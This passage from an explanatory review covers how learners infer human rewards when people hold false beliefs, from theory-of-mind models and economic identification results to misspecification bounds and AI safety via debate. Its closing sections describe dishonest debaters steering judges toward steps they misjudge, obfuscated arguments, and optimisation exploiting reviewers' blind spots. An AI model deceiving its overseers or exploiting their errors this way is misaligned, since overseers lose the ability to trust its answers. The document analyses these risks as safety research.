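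These correlations measure only how well the model agrees with observers, since the animated student had no real beliefs to check against. The model might reproduce mistakes that people share when they guess what others think. The 2017 analysis also left out five scenarios, which had produced most of the largest errors in 2011, because no combination of beliefs and desires could make the student's path rational. Real demonstrators get lost or change their minds, so a learner would encounter such paths regularly.

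The researchers also gave the model a lot of help: every possible arrangement of trucks, the student's exact field of view, the rule he used to update his beliefs, and roughly uniform starting probabilities.

### False beliefs and temptation

The model behind the noodle shop example from Evans and colleagues adds another kind of error. The demonstrator may discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward becomes disproportionately attractive when it is close. The learner jointly infers what the person values, what they believe, how strongly they discount, whether they foresee their own temptation, and how random their choices are. It gives every value within fixed limits the same starting probability.

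A single path has so many possible causes that it is rarely enough to identify the right one. If the person took the long way round because they thought the noodle shop was open, they must also value noodles highly. If they knew it was closed, the path is no evidence of how much they like noodles. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain one such path in their own words and 40 people to explain another. For both paths, the three kinds of explanation that the model ranked as most plausible matched the participants' top three. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation, because temptation explains the paths only if the values of the restaurants fall within a narrow range.

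In another experiment, 50 people saw someone eat at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because it attributed some of the doughnut shop visits to temptation. Of the participants, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is compatible with an even split. A learner that only counted visits would still have been more confident than the participants that the person preferred the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human guesses is a priority for later work.

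### Beliefs about what the controls do

Unlike the students and diners above, who are wrong about the state of the world, the people Reddy and colleagues model are wrong about its dynamics. A pilot, for example, may misjudge how a spacecraft responds to its engines. Their method, inverse soft Q-learning, learns a person's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks where the researchers already know the reward, then uses those beliefs to infer rewards on new tasks.

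An operator controls a robot without knowing that its buttons are mixed up and "left" moves it down. On training tasks with known targets, the operator presses "left" whenever the target is to the left, and the robot moves down each time. The learner has been given the operator's goal, so it infers that the operator believes "left" moves the robot left. When the operator later presses "left" with no known target, the learner infers that they want something on the left, whereas a standard learner would infer a reward further down.

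In the general method, the learner fits a separate Q function to the recorded actions on each training task. It requires all of them to satisfy the second formula above with the known reward for that task and a single shared T, which stands for the person's beliefs. In practice, the algorithm minimises

−log(probability of the recorded actions) + (ρ / 2) × (squared violations of the second formula)

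where ρ sets how heavily violations count. It then keeps T and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the new task, with T in place of the true dynamics.

Knowing the rewards is not enough to infer the person's beliefs if there is only one training task, because the learner could explain anything the person did by supposing that they believed every button led straight to the target. Using several tasks with different targets rules this out, since the same belief has to explain all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce. This helped when the buttons were mixed up in the same way everywhere, but not always when the mix-up varied from place to place.

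Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on simulated operators with scrambled controls in a seven-by-seven grid. The standard method failed to learn the reward, but the same method recovered it accurately when it used beliefs learned in a first step. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. They say their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes the beliefs too hard to learn.

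In the user study, twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds alone and 45 with an assistant. Choosing among 100 random settings of the game's physics, the learner inferred that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The assistant used this to work out where a player expected a key press to take the spacecraft, then fired whichever engines would bring the craft closest to that point.

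| Average over 12 players | Alone | With help |
|---|---|---|
| "My intended actions were carried out" (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I landed between the flags" (1 to 7) | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |

Players landed more often and crashed less often with help (p < 0.0001 for both). Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that the inferred beliefs were accurate. But the help also made the craft 30% slower on average, which would make the game easier whatever players believed about gravity. A comparison with a game that was simply slower would have shown how much the belief model contributed.

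The players may also have known how fast the game was and been unable to keep up. Reddy and colleagues mention that people might understand the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. The distinction may not matter much for inferring goals, since either way the learner avoids concluding that people want to crash. It would matter to anyone hoping to fix the problem by explaining the physics to the players.

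The method's dependence on known rewards is a bigger limitation. In the game, the researchers' reward penalised speed and tilt as well as crashing. If a player enjoyed fast, reckless descents, the learner would have attributed them to a false belief about the physics. The method therefore moves the original problem to the training tasks, where someone has to know what people want. This requirement is reasonable for a landing game with written rules, but much less reasonable for a person's career or medical choices. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed and carry over from the training tasks to the new one.

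### Misunderstood robots

People who rate a robot can also be wrong about its dynamics. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it sensibly avoids the living room. Its owner doesn't know about the problem and gives it a low rating. A standard learner would underestimate how much the owner cares about a clean house, or conclude that the owner dislikes the route.

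Their method infers the owner's reward and beliefs together from ratings, without any tasks where the reward is known. It assumes that people imagine what the robot ought to do, given their own goals and beliefs, and rate it by how closely it matches:

expected rating = highest rating × (product of P(aₜ | sₜ) over n steps)^(1/n)

Here P(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the imagined robot would take the same action.

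The researchers simulated raters who thought that a robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped. Two learners that assumed the raters' beliefs were correct inferred rewards at distances of 27 and 23 from the true rewards, and their estimates moved in the opposite direction to the truth. The new method reduced this error to 12. With a different mix-up, the two learners had errors of 24 and 28, and the new method had an error of 13. The new method's error was still about half that of the other learners, even though the simulated raters followed the kind of rating model that the method assumes.

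In a study, human participants rated a robot that fetched coffee and could carry an umbrella when it rained, at the risk of spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, with 12 usable responses in each group. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but people who saw it expected more spills (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale, p = 0.047). They also cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027). The new method correctly inferred both differences from the ratings. A version that assumed participants' beliefs were correct wrongly inferred that the group who saw the wheeled robot cared more about the rain.

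With only two groups, a guess would get each comparison right half the time, so this is weak evidence that the method works on real people. The robot's appearance changed what people wanted as well as what they believed, so it is hard to trace differences in the ratings to beliefs. Gong and Zhang accept that several combinations of reward and belief can fit the same ratings, and rely on the learner's starting assumptions to choose between them.

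Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tried to vary people's beliefs while keeping their goal the same. They asked 211 people, mostly undergraduates, to help an elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid full of holes. They randomly assigned each participant to read either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery near the holes. Participants then chose between routes, corrected routes by dragging points, and placed obstacles to force a new plan. They never saw the elf move, so they could not learn which description was true.

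The instructions shifted this feedback by about one standard deviation in total. Participants' answers about how likely the elf was to slip mediated a bit more than half of the shift in one visual setting and about a third in the other. The effect did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would not remove the problem.

The cause of the rest is less clear. One question about slipping may not capture everything participants believed. Some participants may also have taken the text as a hint about which routes the researchers wanted, although the researchers worded it as a description of the ground to avoid this. Participants also drew two sets of routes of their own, but the researchers used the first as a baseline and discarded the second. The trial is therefore good evidence about evaluators and only indirect evidence about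 demonstrators.

### Language models that supply the missing beliefs

Recent methods still need to specify how goals and beliefs lead to actions. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) specifies five parts: starting probabilities for goals, starting probabilities for states, a rule for updating beliefs, a Boltzmann planner, and the dynamics. The learner can use these to infer goals and beliefs together from actions, but an error in any of the five can affect both inferences.

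A formula for jointly inferring goals and beliefs doesn't guarantee that the learner will consider false beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts with such a formula but then assumes that the person being observed knows the environment perfectly. That person's beliefs therefore always match the true state, so the learner infers only the goal and the parts of the environment it cannot see.

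Researchers can specify the parts by hand for a food-truck scenario, but not for ordinary life. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate two of them: how likely an action is given a goal and a belief, and how beliefs change as the situation changes. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the earlier step of choosing which mental states to include in the model, and revises the choice as needed. It still assumes that the person acts rationally according to the resulting model.

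A language model could plausibly supply the 0.8 in the restaurant example, since it was trained on a lot of text about when restaurants open. But the conclusion depends heavily on that number. If the model put the chance that the woman believed the restaurant was open below about 0.42, a liking for walking would again be the most likely of the three explanations. Using the language model's estimate also makes the choice model depend on assumptions about what people usually believe, which may be wrong for someone unusual, such as a visitor from a country with different opening hours.

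*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that standard methods treat all demonstrations as equally informative. Its robot asks people for new demonstrations that pay attention to features the first ones left unclear, and gives the new demonstrations more weight when it learns about those features. The researchers tuned the weights on simulated human feedback. This helps with things people overlooked, but someone who wrongly thinks a restaurant is open will still walk to it, even if they pay close attention to it.

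*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns from data how behaviour relates to rewards, even when the behaviour is far from optimal, instead of relying on a planner chosen by hand. This requires training examples from people whose rewards are already known. As with Reddy and colleagues' training tasks, knowledge of those rewards has to come from a source other than the behaviour, because it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward and how they act on it from behaviour alone.

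## Whether behaviour can reveal beliefs and values separately

Economists faced this problem long before reward modelling, when they tried to infer people's probabilities from their bets. A bet depends on how much someone would value the winnings as well as on how likely they think they are to win.

Suppose a woman is choosing insurance against a long illness. Each contract changes her money by x pounds if she falls ill and by y pounds if she stays healthy, and she ranks contracts by

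p(ill) × w(ill) × x + p(healthy) × w(healthy) × y

where p is her probability for each state and w is what an extra pound is worth to her in it. A pound may be worth more to her in illness, because she would have to pay for help at home. Here are two descriptions of her, with invented numbers.

| Description | p(ill), p(healthy) | w(ill), w(healthy) | p × w |
|---|---|---|---|
| She needs money more when ill | 1/2, 1/2 | 2, 1 | 1, 1/2 |
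| She thinks illness is more likely | 2/3, 1/3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1/2 |

Under both descriptions, she will give up as much as £2 in health to get £1 in illness. Both also predict the same choices for every other contract, because her choices depend only on the products in the last column. Any other belief that gives both states some probability also fits if we divide each product by that state's probability to get the weight. For instance, beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 fit with weights of about 1.11 and 5. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) gives the general version of this construction for two states. Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on the state in which it occurs.

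A learner that only predicts her choices can use either description, but one that acts for her with better information must choose between them. Suppose her risk of illness is really 10%, and an assistant with that information finds a contract that pays £1 if she is ill and costs 15p if she is healthy. If a pound is worth 2 to her when ill and 1 when healthy, the contract is worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.065, and the assistant should buy it. If a pound is always worth 1.5, the contract is worth 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 1.5 × 0.15 = −0.0525, and the assistant shouldn't buy it. On one view, which *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) mentions without endorsing, beliefs have no meaning outside a model that separates them from values. Someone who holds that view would still have to pick a description before the assistant could decide whether to buy the contract.

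### Savage's assumption and ways around it

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives a single set of probabilities from a person's choices. Its axioms require people to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, which excludes someone who prefers an umbrella to an ice cream in the rain and the ice cream in the sun. The woman choosing insurance meets this requirement because she prefers more money to less in both states.

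Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same value in every state. His method would therefore assign her a 2/3 probability of illness, even if she thinks the chance is 1/2. *Identification of misreported beliefs* points out that choices can show whether some description with constant values fits a person, but that we need further data to tell whether that description is the true one.

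It isn't obvious what should be treated as having constant value. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that equivalent descriptions of the same choices can hold different things constant. Suppose £1 will buy $2 if one party wins an election and $1 if the other wins, and someone's bets in pounds imply that the probability of a win multiplied by the value of a pound is twice as high for the first party as for the second. If a pound is worth the same to them whoever wins, their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. If a dollar is worth the same whoever wins, a pound is worth twice as much when the first party wins, so their probabilities are equal.

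Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, derive probabilities without restricting how preferences in one state relate to those in another. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) restates their result using a second set of preferences, over lotteries that fix the chance of each state as well as the prize. For example, the woman might have to imagine that a coin toss decides whether she falls ill, then choose between an extra £1 if she is ill and an extra £1.50 if she is healthy. She would take the £1 if her weights are 2 for illness and 1 for health, and the £1.50 if they are equal. Enough of these choices determine the weights, and dividing the products by them gives her beliefs. This assumes that she can set her own beliefs aside when imagining the lottery, and that the same values guide her imagined and real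 choices.

The economist Jacques Drèze looked instead at people who can influence which state occurs. In a simplified version, the woman can take a vaccine that halves her risk of illness. Her choices between contracts with and without the vaccine put both sets of products on one scale. If her probability of illness was 1/2 before the vaccine and her weights are 2 and 1, her products after it are 1/4 × 2 = 1/2 and 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. To explain these products with weights of 1.5 and 1.5, her probabilities would have to be 1/3 and 1/2, which don't add up to 1. That rules out the second pair of weights, but only if the vaccine doesn't change what a pound is worth to her in either state.

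### Planners and rewards

Beliefs are only part of what comes between people's values and their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put everything in between, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and bias, into a planner. Their planner is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward together explain a person if

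planner(reward) = the person's policy

They assume that the learner already knows the complete policy, so a shortage of data cannot be the obstacle. Every possible reward still fits, because for any reward, some planner produces the person's policy. Three simple pairs of planner and reward fit any behaviour. The last column applies them to the woman who walked to a closed restaurant.

| Planner | Reward | Explanation of the walk |
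|---|---|---|
| Returns the same policy for every reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and walks anyway |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to take exactly the steps she takes |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates every step and always makes the worst choice |

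Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has a counterpart that reverses both their goals and their skill at planning. Behaviour that fits a fairly good planner who wants lunch also fits a terrible planner who wants to go hungry.

Beliefs alone can produce such a reversal, as Armstrong and Mindermann show with a game of poker. Alice has a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she calls his bet after he has been playing with great confidence. She may want to win money and believe, given the odds, that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, given his confidence, that he does hold them. The two rewards are exact opposites, and in each case she acts rationally on her belief.

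A system acting for such a person cannot guarantee low regret, where regret is the return it loses by not following the best policy. Whatever policy it follows, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives it a regret of at least half the largest possible.

### Whether simplicity selects the right pair

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation. Running a pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The three pairs in the table add only a few short instructions to the policy, so they are always close to this minimum. A reversed twin is only slightly longer than the original pair, because it adds just a minus sign to the planner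 and another to the reward.

This proves that simplicity can't be relied on to reject the bad pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments but no proof, that the right pair is much more complex than the bad ones. It would have to specify the exact size of each bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They also note that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with themselves on different occasions. They conclude that any judgement about a person's rationality contains a lot of information that isn't in the person's behaviour.

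The disagreement is weak evidence for the conjecture. Observers may disagree about someone's beliefs because some of the observers are wrong, and their mistakes are little evidence of how complex the beliefs are. If people act by planning from beliefs and values, the shortest program for their behaviour may carry out the same planning. The right pair of beliefs and values would then be roughly as short to describe as the wrong pairs. The learner still could not choose between them, but favouring simpler explanations would not lead it to a wrong pair.

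Two explanations that are "roughly as short" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, makes one explanation about a million times more probable than another. Either the right pair or its reversed twin could have that advantage, depending on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result is false in some languages. For example, a language could encode the right pair as a single 0, but its designer would already need to know which pair was right.

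Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the bad pairs still count as simple when the measure includes running time, if planners can read the code of the reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table. But a learner could then use the first pair in some situations and the second in others, dividing the complexity between the planner and the reward in any proportion.

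People nevertheless work out what others want and believe all the time, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational and which goals are likely. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them, and they hope a few would be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data. Knowing how a person reaches decisions might also help. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour, but we would still have to know what its variables stood for.

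### Evidence that could break the tie

The most direct way to get extra evidence is to ask people for their probabilities, as the economist Charles Manski recommended in *Measuring Expectations* (2004). A learner that uses the answers has to assume that people know their own probabilities and report them honestly.

Paying people for accuracy encourages honesty, but it lets state-dependent values affect their reports again. Under one common rule, the woman reports a probability r of illness and earns £100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if she falls ill and £100 × (1 − r²) if she doesn't. If a pound is worth the same to her in both states, she does best to report what she believes. If she believes the chance is 1/2 but gives money a weight of 2 when ill and 1 when well, she does best to report 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3, the same number Savage's method would give. Even a learner that knows someone's beliefs exactly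 may be unable to recover all their values if that person can't tell some outcomes apart.

In tasks with known rewards, like those Reddy and colleagues used, researchers can infer people's beliefs from their behaviour because the values are already fixed. This works only if the researchers are right about what people want in those tasks.

Watching people in varied environments also partly helps. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2016 work by Amin and Singh on the ambiguity that remains when a learner sees optimal behaviour in only one environment. Seeing optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics removes that ambiguity. But people act optimally in a new environment only if they understand it, and the woman who walked to the closed restaurant did not understand hers.

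Variation is more useful when researchers control what people know. They could tell the woman that the restaurant is closed, or show Alice Bob's cards, and see whether the behaviour changes. This works only if people believe what they are told, keep the same values, and act sensibly on their beliefs. The last condition is needed because a reversed twin fits the new behaviour too. The Alignment Theorem similarly separates rewards from forecasts by assuming how people choose between clips.

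A learner can also try to infer the planner from data. Shah and colleagues did this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* by training a neural network to imitate how people plan. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this approach assumes either that people plan nearly rationally or that the learner can train on tasks with known rewards. The approach sometimes inferred rewards better than a method that assumed the wrong bias, but this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what researchers already know about human biases.

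Knowing someone's bias can make their actions more informative. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a demonstrator near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes nearby. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their action gives no information about the rewards. An overly optimistic person risks falling in and heads for the larger reward. A learner that knew about the optimism could tell which reward the person preferred, but it would have to learn about the optimism some other way.

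### When small errors in the model do large damage

No model of human beliefs will be perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) examine which errors in the choice model still let a learner infer a reward that ranks policies correctly. They find that a learner using the Boltzmann formula can get the ranking right even with a completely wrong value of β, which sets how random people's choices are. But the ranking is not guaranteed to be right if the learner's model is wrong about the dynamics people have in mind or how they discount the future.

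That result required the ranking to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate's follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that nearly correct dynamics don't guarantee a nearly correct ranking, contrary to what they had presumed. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. If the dynamics contain any error, however small, a learner that uses one of the standard choice models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

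For example, a woman might believe she has a 50% chance of winning a gamble when the real chance is 51%. The learner can infer how much she thinks the gamble is worth compared with refusing it. But it knows the real chance and assumes that she does too, so it treats her estimate as what the gamble is really worth to her.

| Value to her of winning and losing | What she thinks the gamble is worth | What it is really worth to her |
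|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and −1,002 | −1 | 19.02 |
| 10 and −12 | −1 | −0.78 |
| 1 and −1.002 | −0.001 | 0.019 |

In the first row, an error of one percentage point leads the learner to refuse a gamble that is worth 19 to her. The learner misjudges the gamble's value by the error in the probability times the difference between the two outcomes. A tiny error in the probability can therefore reverse the decision if the stakes are high enough and the gains and losses nearly cancel out, as can happen in important medical and financial decisions.

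In the third row, all the values are a thousand times smaller. The learner still makes the wrong decision, but she loses only 0.019 by it. Skalse and Abate's distance is the same for the first and third rows, because it doesn't depend on the overall size of the rewards.

The same thing happens when the learner slightly misjudges how often people choose each option, a case that *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* also examines. With β = 1, someone who values one option 0.01 more than another picks it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point could reverse the inferred preference, although neither person would lose much by getting the option they value less.

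### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove one discouraging result and one encouraging result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The discouraging result is that a learner can infer a badly wrong reward even when its model of the person is almost exactly right, because the person's behaviour may differ from the model at precisely the actions the learner happened to see.

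Suppose someone sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the learner sees them choose 0.9 once. The person generally prefers low settings, but is a billion times more likely to choose a setting in a tiny interval around 0.9 than the learner's model predicts. If the interval is a trillionth of the dial wide, they choose a setting in it only about once in a thousand times, so the model describes almost all their behaviour well. But from the one choice it saw, the learner wrongly concludes that they prefer high settings. Hong and colleagues consider a case like this unlikely in practice.

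Their encouraging result assumes log-concavity. Roughly, as the learner raises its estimate of how much someone values something, an action that has become less likely can't become more likely again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, won't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more attractive to them. The average squared error in the reward's parameters is then at most

(2 / c) × divergence between the person's policy and the learner's model of it

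where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the divergence is averaged over the situations the person meets. Because the bound is on the squared error, a divergence four times smaller only halves the guaranteed distance from the true parameters.

For a person with false beliefs about the dynamics, Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence itself:

divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × highest reward / (1 − γ)² × largest error in the dynamics

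With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 800 times the error. A belief of 50% instead of 51% counts as an error of 0.02, because the probabilities of both outcomes are off by 0.01. The limit is then 16, which is too loose to be useful in a particular case, but because the limit is proportional to the error, the damage shrinks to zero as the error does.

Hong and colleagues tested the prediction in three small grids where the demonstrator underestimated how often they would slip, and in a version of Lunar Lander where the demonstrator misjudged the engines' power. In both, small differences between the learner's model of the demonstrator and the demonstrator's actual behaviour went with small errors in the inferred reward. They also trained a policy to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing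 pad. As they moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards this policy, the inferred reward became more accurate.

The learner in these experiments had to infer only one number, either the reward for reaching the goal or the position of the landing pad. It already knew the rest of the reward function, so it could not make most of the mistakes in Skalse and Abate's proofs. The test with human data also improved the learner's model by mixing in increasing amounts of the right answer. Researchers who don't know how people really behave can't do this, and could improve their model in one respect while making it worse in another.

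*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* criticises Hong and colleagues' encouraging result on other grounds. It calls log-concavity opaque and notes that they do not establish when to expect it. They also assume that only one reward fits the data best, which is usually false. Their measure of distance can be misleading because it places wanting something very slightly close to wanting very slightly to avoid it, although the two call for opposite policies.

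Both sets of results can be true because they cover different cases. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward function, including those with very high stakes that nearly cancel out. Hong and colleagues limit the size of the rewards, assume a smooth relation between rewards and choices, and average over the data the learner might see. If we know that the woman's gamble can't win or lose her more than 12, an error of one percentage point can change its value by at most 0.24, and the learner goes wrong only when the gamble is close to break-even. Skalse and Abate agree that ruling out some reward functions in advance could avoid their negative results, provided the true one isn't ruled out. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could infer a terrible reward without knowing it.

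### Whether more comparisons help

Ratings raise the same issue. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) derive a bound on the error in a reward learned from people's comparisons of trajectories. Their learner can't observe the true state of the environment, so it estimates the state from observations using an imperfect model, then fits the reward with the Bradley-Terry formula. One part of the error in the reward shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The other part depends on how wrong the state estimates are, and more comparisons don't reduce it. When the error in the estimates is small, this second part is roughly proportional to the square root of that error, so halving it requires estimates that are four times as accurate.

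This theorem allows the learner to have mistaken beliefs, but it assumes that people's comparisons follow the correct probabilities, given what they and the learner have observed. It therefore doesn't cover evaluators like those who mistook the hovering robot hand for a successful grasp. The last stage of the proof, however, depends only on the gap between the beliefs behind the comparisons and the beliefs the learner uses. That stage should also work for evaluators with false beliefs, if we can put an upper bound on the gap between their beliefs and the learner's model of those beliefs. Asking people for their probabilities is one way to estimate the gap, but the theorem requires a bound for every trajectory in the data.

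The numerical guarantee is also very weak for long trajectories. One of its factors grows exponentially with length and, with rewards of at most 1, reaches about 485 million after ten steps. To limit the learner's own errors, the proof also requires the environment to keep changing at random, so that old mistakes about its state stop mattering. A failed software installation doesn't meet that requirement, because it stays failed until someone notices and fixes it.

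## What debate assumes about its judge

Reward modelling and inverse reinforcement learning have to work with whatever people already believe. Debate is meant to correct mistaken beliefs before the judge gives a verdict, by rewarding a second system for exposing the first one's errors. In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, the two systems may give the same answer or different ones before they start to argue. The judge then picks a winner according to an instruction, such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing".

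"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge who wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side resigns because it doesn't expect to change the judge's mind again. It doesn't stop as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Alaska before hearing Bob's reply. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was enough to defeat her first answer.

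A debater can win by refuting a single claim, so the debate follows one line of argument and leaves out other relevant points, such as the beaches. If both sides play well, that line should be the one that decides the question.

### What the judge has to get right

Debate assumes that the judge can correctly assess a claim once it is small enough, such as whether getting a passport in two weeks is soon enough, and will change their mind when an argument warrants it. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by prior beliefs instead of its validity. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may need premises to refute it that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. The assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie therefore depends on the judge as well as the debaters.

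The rules also require some unnatural judgements. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak point, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, Bob should lose even if the judge finds the other point convincing. In a debate about a very long proof, the judge may have to check an inference that uses unfamiliar terms. For example, if forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, then the free functor is unique. Someone who doesn't know what a functor is can check that this follows, but Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy about relying on that kind of check.

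### What the complexity-theory analogy shows

Irving and colleagues study what a limited judge can decide by replacing the person with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the algorithm can solve the problems in the class P. If another system proposes solutions for it to check, it can also decide those in NP. With a debate of enough turns, it can decide those in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

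Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice says how many primes there are up to 100 and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. Alice splits it again, and after about seven rounds they reach a single number, which the judge checks. Each extra round doubles the range, so 100 rounds could cover more numbers than any computer could check one by one.

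The result shows that a judge's limited time does not by itself limit what debate can settle, but it is much weaker evidence about human judges. The theorem proves that a suitable judge exists for each problem, whereas developers have to use people as they are. The theorem's judge is also an algorithm that never misjudges the final claim, and its debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues say these arguments are only analogies. They expect debate to work once judges are good enough, but don't know whether people are good enough.

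A small mistake by the judge can change which answer wins. Suppose the judge believes that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime, but is right about the other 99 numbers from 1 to 100. There are 25 primes in that range. If Alice claims 26 and always places the extra prime in the part of the range that contains 91, the debate ends at 91 and the judge rules for her. If she claims 25, Bob can lead the debate to 91 and win. The only winning answer is therefore 26, the count that matches the judge's beliefs.

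### Why a good average is not enough

If an argument has 100 steps and the judge has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each one, the probability of judging them all correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. There is therefore about a 63% chance that the judge would misjudge at least one step.

| Chance of misjudging each step | At least one error in 10 steps | In 100 steps | In 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
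| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A debater who knows which step the judge will misjudge can steer the debate towards it, so the figures in the table matter more than the judge's 99% accuracy when the debate ends on a random step. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges. With five judges who err independently, the 63% would fall to about 0.1%, but voting doesn't help against a false belief that most of the judges share.

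In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, errors became concentrated in this way. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, argued for different labels, and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as the judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in debate. Its errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies in the debates were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

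The rules probably contributed to this. Debaters could not reveal black pixels, so an honest debater couldn't point to a gap that would rule out an 8. Debate made the judge more accurate overall, but the debaters still found this weakness and used it. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect a similar pattern when AI systems do alignment research. They argue that optimisation will leave the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch.

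### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can always tell which half contains the lie, because the theory assumes he has unlimited computing power. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem when they tested debates between people, and they call it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

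Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above it, and so must be prime. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without factoring the number. When the honest debater presents a proof that the test is reliable, the dishonest one can likewise reply that some step must be wrong without saying which.

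Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. But they found they could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater then assumes the subclaim and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the chance that all ten subclaims are true after ten such choices is only about 0.1%, so the debater almost certainly has a false claim to build on.

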